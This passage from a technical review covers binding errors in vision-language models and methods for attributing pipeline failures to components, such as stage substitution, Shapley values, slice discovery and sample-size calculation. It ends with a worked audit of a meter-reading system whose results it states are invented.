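The probe directions mostly failed. A direction that helps a classifier detect a concept may therefore have little effect on the model's output, which is a good reason not to treat a successful probe as an explanation.

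The researchers then gave the models a visual search test with 2 to 40 coloured shapes. For each image, they calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors of the target and the object most similar to it. As this similarity rose, the models more often missed targets that were present and reported targets that were absent. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent.

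These correlations probably overstate how informative the vectors are. They use averages over groups of trials, which smooth out most of the variation. Images with more objects are also more likely to include one that closely resembles the target, so part of the effect may come from the number of objects. The similarity depends mostly on whether two objects share a colour or a shape, and Campbell and colleagues had already linked these shared features to errors without looking inside a model.

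A test on shades of colour gives better evidence that the vectors add something. The models chose which of several coloured squares was most like a target colour. Their confidence correlated more strongly with the similarity between concept vectors (0.78 to 0.84) than with distance on a standard colour wheel (0.60 to 0.66). But vector similarity was hardly better than the colour wheel at predicting which square a model chose, and the test doesn't require pairing a colour with a shape.

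### How much of the pairing the vision encoder keeps

A vision encoder could also lose the pairing before the language model receives anything. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, a study from June 2026, measured how much of it survives. Their images each contained 18 objects, drawn from the 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes. If $O$ is the list of objects present and $Z$ is the encoder's output, they define the binding information in $Z$ as

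$$I(O; Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z).$$

$H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the list before one sees $Z$, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the test images, $H(O)$ was 39.9 bits. The researchers estimated the remaining uncertainty from the errors of probes that predicted the list from $Z$.

Many encoders produce a vector for each patch and a *summary token*, a single vector for the whole image. For the encoder DINOv2-Large, the best probe recovered 48.5 per cent of the binding information from the summary token and 92.2 per cent from the patch vectors. Probes on the summary token were much better at identifying which colours and shapes were present than at matching them. The summary token therefore kept most of the features but lost much of the pairing, as one would expect if it were close to a sum.

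The summary token appears to hold less than half of the binding information, though a better probe might find more. But a probe with about one fiftieth as many parameters found 44.9 per cent, so making the probe larger seems to help little.

Vision-language models usually pass the patch vectors to the language model, so the loss of information in the summary token matters more for systems such as CLIP, which compare an image with a caption using one vector for each. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) report in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that probes can recover the objects from CLIP's image vector or from its text vector, yet CLIP often fails to match the image with the right caption.

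Uselis and colleagues suggest that CLIP combines features differently for each object, so its image and text encoders don't learn a common rule that works for new combinations. Small models they trained from scratch learned such a rule when given enough varied examples. These models multiplied colour and shape vectors as well as adding them. Multiplication preserves which colour belongs to which shape, since red × square + blue × circle is generally different from red × circle + blue × square. A single vector can therefore represent several objects correctly, at least in small artificial scenes.

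### Pointing to one object at a time

A model can also process objects one at a time by *pointing*, which means writing each object's coordinates before it answers. Haputhanthri and colleagues examined Molmo-7B, an open-weight model trained to point. Its attention in layer 19 moved from object to object in step with the coordinates it wrote, although its training had specified only what text to write, not where to attend.

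When the researchers replaced the attention for one object with that for another, the model became more likely to write the other object's coordinates. If the other object came later in the model's usual order, the model continued from there and omitted the objects in between. So the attention helped control the output, and a single misdirected step could make the model omit several objects.

One version of Qwen2.5-VL was then trained to give the answer directly, and another to list the coordinates, shape and colour of each object first. In the search task, the training images contained 50 letters and at most one target. Both versions were almost perfect on new images with one target. More targets should make the task easier, but only the version that listed the objects first remained accurate. The other had apparently learned some regularity of the training images instead of how to search.

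The gap appears even larger in counting. After training on images with up to 10 objects, the version that pointed still counted well with 11 to 15, while the accuracy of the direct version fell to 0 per cent. The direct version may have learned to give only numbers up to 10, because it never saw a higher answer in this training.

The study concludes that learning to point eliminates binding errors. This is a reasonable reading of the search results, but the tests measured the accuracy of the final answer, not the number of wrong pairings. Better support comes from versions of the training that changed only the format. Accuracy was highest when the model gave each object's coordinates before describing it. It was lower when the model described each object first, and also when it wrote dots in place of the coordinates, so the extra text alone doesn't account for the improvement.

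### Whether pointing is a form of segmentation

A list of coordinates resembles the output of a cutting stage because it divides the scene into parts, and a person can check it. Two points on one object would reveal a split error, and an object without a point would reveal an omission. An investigator could also replace the model's coordinates with the true ones and see how many errors remain, as in stage substitution.

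A model that points to an object still has access to the whole image when it names the colour and shape at that point, so it can still include a feature of a neighbouring object. It also alternates between locating and naming objects, whereas a segment-then-classify pipeline finishes segmenting before it classifies. In this respect, pointing is closer to the attention decoders that read words letter by letter, except that the model writes out the position instead of keeping it in a decoder's memory.

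The position IDs in Qwen2-VL suggest that a model can have an internal version of this stage without being trained to point. If so, pointing would strengthen and expose something the network already does, more than it would restore something its designers removed. This is an interpretation, since nobody has shown that the written coordinates and the position IDs are the same mechanism.

Pointing also reintroduces the assumption that each thing in the scene has its own location. When one person almost completely hides another, the two may share a point, and drifting smoke has no obvious point. The studies of pointing mostly used separate letters and shapes, which don't pose this problem.

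### From coloured shapes to ordinary photographs

Most of the evidence comes from simple shapes on plain backgrounds. These scenes let researchers control which features the objects share, but photographs also have shading, texture and context, which might help a model or confuse it more. The steering results carried over to photographs, but the benefits of pointing did so only partly. On photographs with more objects than in training, the model that pointed counted better than the version that answered directly, but both had difficulty even with the object counts they had trained on.

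Overlap also makes binding harder. In computer-generated scenes of solid objects, Huang and colleagues lowered the camera so that the objects hid more of one another. The share of binding information that a probe found, beyond what the features alone provide, fell from 58.7 to 45.0 per cent. The probe used the summary token and an average of the patch vectors, so the individual patch vectors may have kept more of this information.

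Research on the internal causes of binding errors also covers few models. Assouel and colleagues studied only one, and the other studies of complete vision-language models looked inside models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Declan Campbell co-wrote four of the studies, including the only two that patched activity in complete vision-language models, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

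Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes, like the ones that failed at steering, may detect information that the network doesn't use. Activation patching avoids this problem but requires access to the model's internal activity, which commercial models don't offer. Outsiders have to test these models by controlled perturbation, for example by recolouring one object so that it no longer shares a colour with its neighbour and checking whether the error disappears.

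## Assigning a failure to a component

When two parts of a system are both at fault, each part's share of the blame depends on how one measures it. In the Ticketmaster CAPTCHA solver, perfect segmentation would have raised the success rate from 4.9 to 29.7 per cent, perfect recognition would have raised it to 16.6 per cent, and both together would have raised it to 100 per cent. The gains from the separate repairs, 24.8 and 11.7 percentage points, add up to 36.5 points, but making both repairs gains 95.1 points.

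Let $v(S)$ be the success rate after someone repairs the set of stages $S$. For stages $a$ and $b$, the *interaction* is

$$I = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

which is 58.6 points here. *From Outcomes to Components* (2026) uses the same kind of term to judge repairs that language models propose. A positive value means that one repair increases the gain from the other.

### Averaging over the order of repair

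If an engineer repairs the stages one at a time and credits each with the improvement that follows, the credit each stage receives depends on the order of the repairs.

| Order | Credit to segmentation | Credit to recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation first | 24.8 | 70.3 |
| Recognition first | 83.4 | 11.7 |
| Average | 54.1 | 41.0 |

The average over all orders is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory. For a set $N$ of $n$ stages, the value for stage $i$ is

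$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the stages in $S$ come before $i$. The values always add up to the total gain, whereas TIDE, the tool for object detectors, leaves joint gains unassigned. The calculation requires running every combination of repairs, which takes 8 runs for three stages and 1,024 for ten. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which traces failures to single steps of AI agents, therefore estimates the values from a random sample of orders.

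A Shapley value divides up responsibility, but it's a poor guide to what to repair first. An engineer who has time to repair only the segmentation will gain 24.8 points, not 54.1. The order of repair matters here only because the gains are measured in percentage points. Perfect segmentation multiplies the success rate by about 6 and perfect recognition by about 3.4, whichever comes first.

If repairing a component improves the results, that component was holding the system back, but a repair that brings no gain is harder to interpret because a later component may hide the benefit. In *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, Alzahrani (2026) tested a program that manages a simulated investment portfolio. Giving the program the true state of the market made no clear difference. However, the next component kept only 29 per cent of the difference in average returns between good markets and crises, so it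 could have hidden any benefit. Alzahrani therefore counts such a result as unresolved.

Later stages can also fail by themselves. *MoDitector* (2025) gave a simulated self-driving system the true bounding boxes for all objects, which prevented 89.2 per cent of the failures it had linked to perception. In the remaining cases, the later modules sometimes made unsafe decisions even with correct boxes.

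### Repairing a captioning system by hand

Stage substitution needs the correct output for each stage, which is often unavailable. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, paid online workers to produce it. They studied a system that writes captions for photographs in three stages:

1. A visual detector lists words for what is in the photograph, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
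2. A language model, which has no access to the photograph, turns the words into 500 likely captions.
3. A reranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

The researchers used 1,000 photographs. Workers corrected the output of one stage, and the later stages ran on the corrected version. For the detector, workers added or removed objects and activities. For the language model, workers marked captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and the researchers removed these. For the reranker, workers chose the best of its top ten captions. Workers also rated the final captions from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most workers gave it a 4 or 5.

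| Repair | Satisfactory captions (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1 | +11.3 |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1 | −0.7 |
| Detector, both | 68.0 | +10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3 | +1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6 | +15.8 |
| All three stages | 86.9 | +29.1 |

The system's designers had expected a better detector to help more than a better reranker. The gains from repairing each of the three stages separately add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from repairing all of them together, so the stages interacted much less overall than in the CAPTCHA solver. The results don't include repairs to pairs of stages, which are needed to calculate Shapley values.

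The repairs weren't equally thorough, which affects the ranking. Workers could reject the language model's bad captions but couldn't write better ones, so a better language model would probably help by more than 1.5 points. For one photograph, the corrected word list included "horse", but none of the language model's captions described the scene, because the model gave such an unusual scene a low probability. The reranker's repair was also limited, because most workers found no good caption among the ten for 19.2 per cent of the photographs.

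Repairing and rating everything cost at most $1,850. That is cheap compared with building a better component only to find that it doesn't help.

### When a better part makes the whole worse

Correcting the detector's activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions by about 7 in 1,000 photographs. This could easily be chance, but individual examples show how a correction can do harm. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. With a corrected list, the system wrote a caption about a person instead, because the language model gave a teddy bear with glasses a low probability.

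Nushi and colleagues also point out that engineers may have tuned a later stage to suppress an earlier stage's mistakes. Suppose a cutting stage always leaves a sliver of the next digit at the right edge of each piece. A classifier trained on these pieces learns to ignore the right edge. If an engineer then corrects the cuts, the right edge contains part of the digit itself, and the classifier may read an 8 as a 6. Stage substitution would then make the old cuts look better than perfect ones.

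Retraining the classifier on correct pieces would probably solve this problem, but retraining doesn't always help. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studied a system that estimates distances from a pair of cameras and then detects cars and pedestrians in 3D. The first stage measures *disparity*, the shift in a point's position between the two images, which is larger for nearby points. The researchers reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21 and retrained the detectors, but average precision for cars still fell from 39.91 to 38.75 with one detector and from 33.64 to 32.78 with another.

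The new disparity model was better at short range but worse at long range, where most of the cars were. The first stage had therefore improved by its own measure, but not at the distances that mattered most for car detection. A drop of about one point could be chance, since training the same network twice rarely gives the same score. The first detector's pedestrian score fell by almost seven points, from 34.42 to 27.64, which is harder to attribute to chance.

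The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisier data on distant pedestrians had made training harder. When they left distant pedestrians out of the training data, the new disparity model raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20.

The gain from making a stage perfect doesn't predict the gain from improving it slightly. The first car detector scored 68.06 with the true disparities, so stage substitution would correctly show that disparity was a large source of error. But an actual improvement in disparity made the system worse.

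### Systems without separate stages

In an end-to-end model, an investigator has to change the input or the internal activity instead of a stage's output. Image gain is a version of the third method in this table, and activation patching is a version of the fourth.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled perturbation | The output depends on the property that changed | Which part of the model uses that property |
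| Supplying the correct region | The model can read the region when it receives it separately | Whether it first failed to find the region or lacked detail |
| Removing the image | How far the text alone predicts the answer | Whether a wrong answer came from misreading or from guessing |
| Internal intervention | A particular internal signal affects the output | Whether that signal caused errors that occur without the intervention |

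Supplying the correct region changes several things at once, as it did when olmOCR read newspaper regions one at a time. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these changes in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*. They collected questions that three vision-language models answered wrongly from a whole image but correctly after also receiving an enlarged crop of the right region. They then tried more limited kinds of help in turn: reusing the model's existing visual tokens for the region, removing the background or re-encoding the region at the same size, and enlarging the pixels the model had already received.

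In one condition, the first image had a seventeenth of the original's pixels. Adding a second image that enlarged the relevant part of the first, with no new detail, still corrected 47 to 73 per cent of the failures, depending on the benchmark. Enlarging a random region of the same size corrected 1 to 3 per cent, so the improvement depended on which region was enlarged. Most of these failures therefore didn't result from missing pixels, although the model needed more visual tokens to use the pixels it had.

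A random crop is an important control. In *Look Where It Counts* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B answered 72 per cent of questions correctly from the full image alone and 71 per cent when it was also given a random crop.

Shrinking the image used for one step at a time can help distinguish failures to find a region from failures to read it. *Region-Level Policy Optimization for Fine-grained MLLM Perception* (2026) shrank either the scene in which a model had to find the region or the crop it had to read. At a reduction factor of six, the model's accuracy was 18.2 percentage points higher when only the scene was shrunk than when only the crop was. The test excluded questions that the model could confidently answer without the image.

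Controlled perturbation is also useful when a system has stages but nobody has labelled their correct outputs. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, tested a rail-inspection system in which an object detector passes signs and signals to specialised classifiers. They ran each image with and without simulated fog, snow or blur and recorded every module's output. A module failed if its output changed more than the rules for that module allowed, for example if a box's overlap with the original (IoU) fell to 0.9 or less. A module's blame score was the share of system failures in which it also failed.

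This method measures consistency, not accuracy, so a module that makes the same mistake on both images passes. Chowdhury and D'Souza warn that the first module to break a rule may not be the cause, because an earlier error may have broken no rule. Their algorithm also adds to a classifier's score whenever the classifier runs on only one of the two images. But the detector decides whether a classifier runs, so the algorithm attributes some of the detector's inconsistencies to the classifier.

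### Searching for groups of failures

An investigator who does not know which property of the images to change can use a *slice discovery* program, which looks for groups of similar images on which a model often fails. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one that works in three steps.

1. A network such as CLIP turns each image into a vector that lies close to the vectors of phrases describing it.
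2. A statistical model sorts the images into groups with similar vectors, true labels and predictions.
3. The program subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class from the group's own average, and picks the phrase whose vector best matches the result.

If $z_i$, $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the vector, true label and prediction for image $i$, the second step chooses groups $S_j$ that maximise

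$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to the labels and predictions and less to how alike the images are, so that each group contains one kind of error.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases with planted weaknesses, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some cases, a type of image was rare in the training data. In others, the training labels were often wrong, or the correct label was correlated with something irrelevant, such as sky in pictures of birds. Domino found 36 per cent of the planted weaknesses, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs with irrelevant correlations, grouping images by their true and predicted labels worked better than Domino.

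Domino sorts whole images, but an object detector may fail on one object in an image and succeed on the rest. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from possible explanations for the failures. A language model proposes conditions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", partly from descriptions of regions in the test images. A vision-language model then scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the score rises.

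One measure of success is *precision at 10*, the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the true group. On planted correlations in photographs, GH-ESD scored 0.64 to 0.69 and Domino 0.24 to 0.27. On 21 kinds of detector failure defined by experts, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and the next best method 0.63. GH-ESD's conditions covered 90 per cent of the experts' kinds of failure, though about a quarter of its 102 conditions matched none of them. These last two figures may be too favourable, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both proposed conditions and judged whether they matched. The researchers had also removed all other errors from the test data, whereas real data would contain them.

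Some searches can also help identify the stage responsible for a failure. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures in models that first predict a list of properties and then use only those to predict the answer. In one test, the model added two digits shown side by side. The planted failures involved pairs of 1s without their usual red colour and a shortage of pairs of 2s. CB-SLICE had a precision at 10 of 0.95 or 1.00, depending on how the model had been trained, compared with 0.44 or 0.41 for Domino.

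CB-SLICE also found a failure that nobody had planted, in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2. This fault was in the first stage. With the uncoloured 1s, the model recognised both digits but gave the wrong sum, so that fault was in the second stage. CB-SLICE needs a complete set of labelled properties, which few image collections have.

A search can't find a failing group that has no members in the test images. If every house number in the test set has at most five digits, the search won't reveal that the reader can't handle six. Domino assumes that the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so both sets may lack the same kinds of image. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give a false sense of security.

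Even a random test set of 1,000 images has about a 37 per cent chance of missing a type that makes up one image in 1,000. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which studies image generators, looks for failures by creating new inputs instead of relying on a fixed collection. For a system that reads images, this means making images that break each assumption, by photographing, drawing or editing.

### How many images a test needs

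Suppose that one group of images has a true failure rate of 5 per cent and another has 10 per cent. An investigator who accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference needs, in each group,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.90\big)}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 432 \text{ images}.$$

With 100 images in each group, the test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Testing whether one group's rate is above a fixed standard of 5 per cent takes about 185 images if the true rate is 10 per cent. These figures assume that the images are independent, and 432 photographs of the same 20 objects provide much less information. Comparing two versions of a system on the same images usually takes fewer than 432, because the difficulties in the images are the same for both versions.

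### An audit of a meter reader

Suppose a water company reads meters from customers' photographs. Its program finds the row of number wheels, cuts it into five cells, labels the digit in each cell, and combines the labels into a reading. Customers have complained about wrong bills. The results in this example are invented.

1. List what the system assumes about how the image divides. The meter reader assumes that there are five wheels of equal width and that each shows one whole digit.
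2. Decide what counts as the right answer. A wheel turning from 4 to 5 shows half of each digit. The company decides that it counts as a 4 until the turn is complete. Two people label the same photographs separately, and the company clarifies the rule wherever they disagree.
3. Collect images that break one assumption at a time, and similar images that break none. The company needs photographs of half-turned wheels and of six-wheel meters. If its archive has too few, staff can take new ones. To tell failure rates of 5 and 10 per cent apart, it collects 432 photographs for each group, all of different meters.
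4. Run the whole system and sort the errors by type. On six-wheel meters, the program leaves out a digit. On half-turned wheels, it reads 70 per cent of the meters correctly, and its wrong readings have the right number of digits.
5. Replace each stage's output with the correct one, alone and in combination. For half-turned wheels, correct cells raise the success rate only from 70 to 71 per cent, but correct labels lower it to 40 per cent. The classifier usually gives a half-turned wheel the higher digit, and the combining stage has learned to subtract 1 when the wheel to the right shows a 9. Removing the subtraction alone lowers the success rate to 35 per cent. Correcting the labels and removing the subtraction together raise it to 96 per cent.
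6. Calculate the shares of blame, but choose the repair from the separate results. The Shapley values for these two repairs are 15.5 points for the labels and 10.5 for the combining stage. Both are positive, although either repair alone would do harm. Correct cells add only one more point after both repairs, so the cutting stage matters little for this group.
7. If the system has no stages, change its input instead. For a vision-language model, the company could supply a crop of the wheels and, as a control, a random crop of the same size. It could also edit one wheel to show an unlikely digit, or blank out the photograph. If the model's instructions include last month's reading and it returns a similar number for a blank photograph, it can produce a plausible reading without looking at the meter.
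8. Search the remaining errors for groups, then go back to the list of assumptions. Any assumption that no test image breaks remains untested, however low the error rate is.
9. Make the repair and test it on new photographs, including ordinary ones. The company should replace the classifier and the combining stage in the same update, and test them on meters that it didn't use in the earlier steps.
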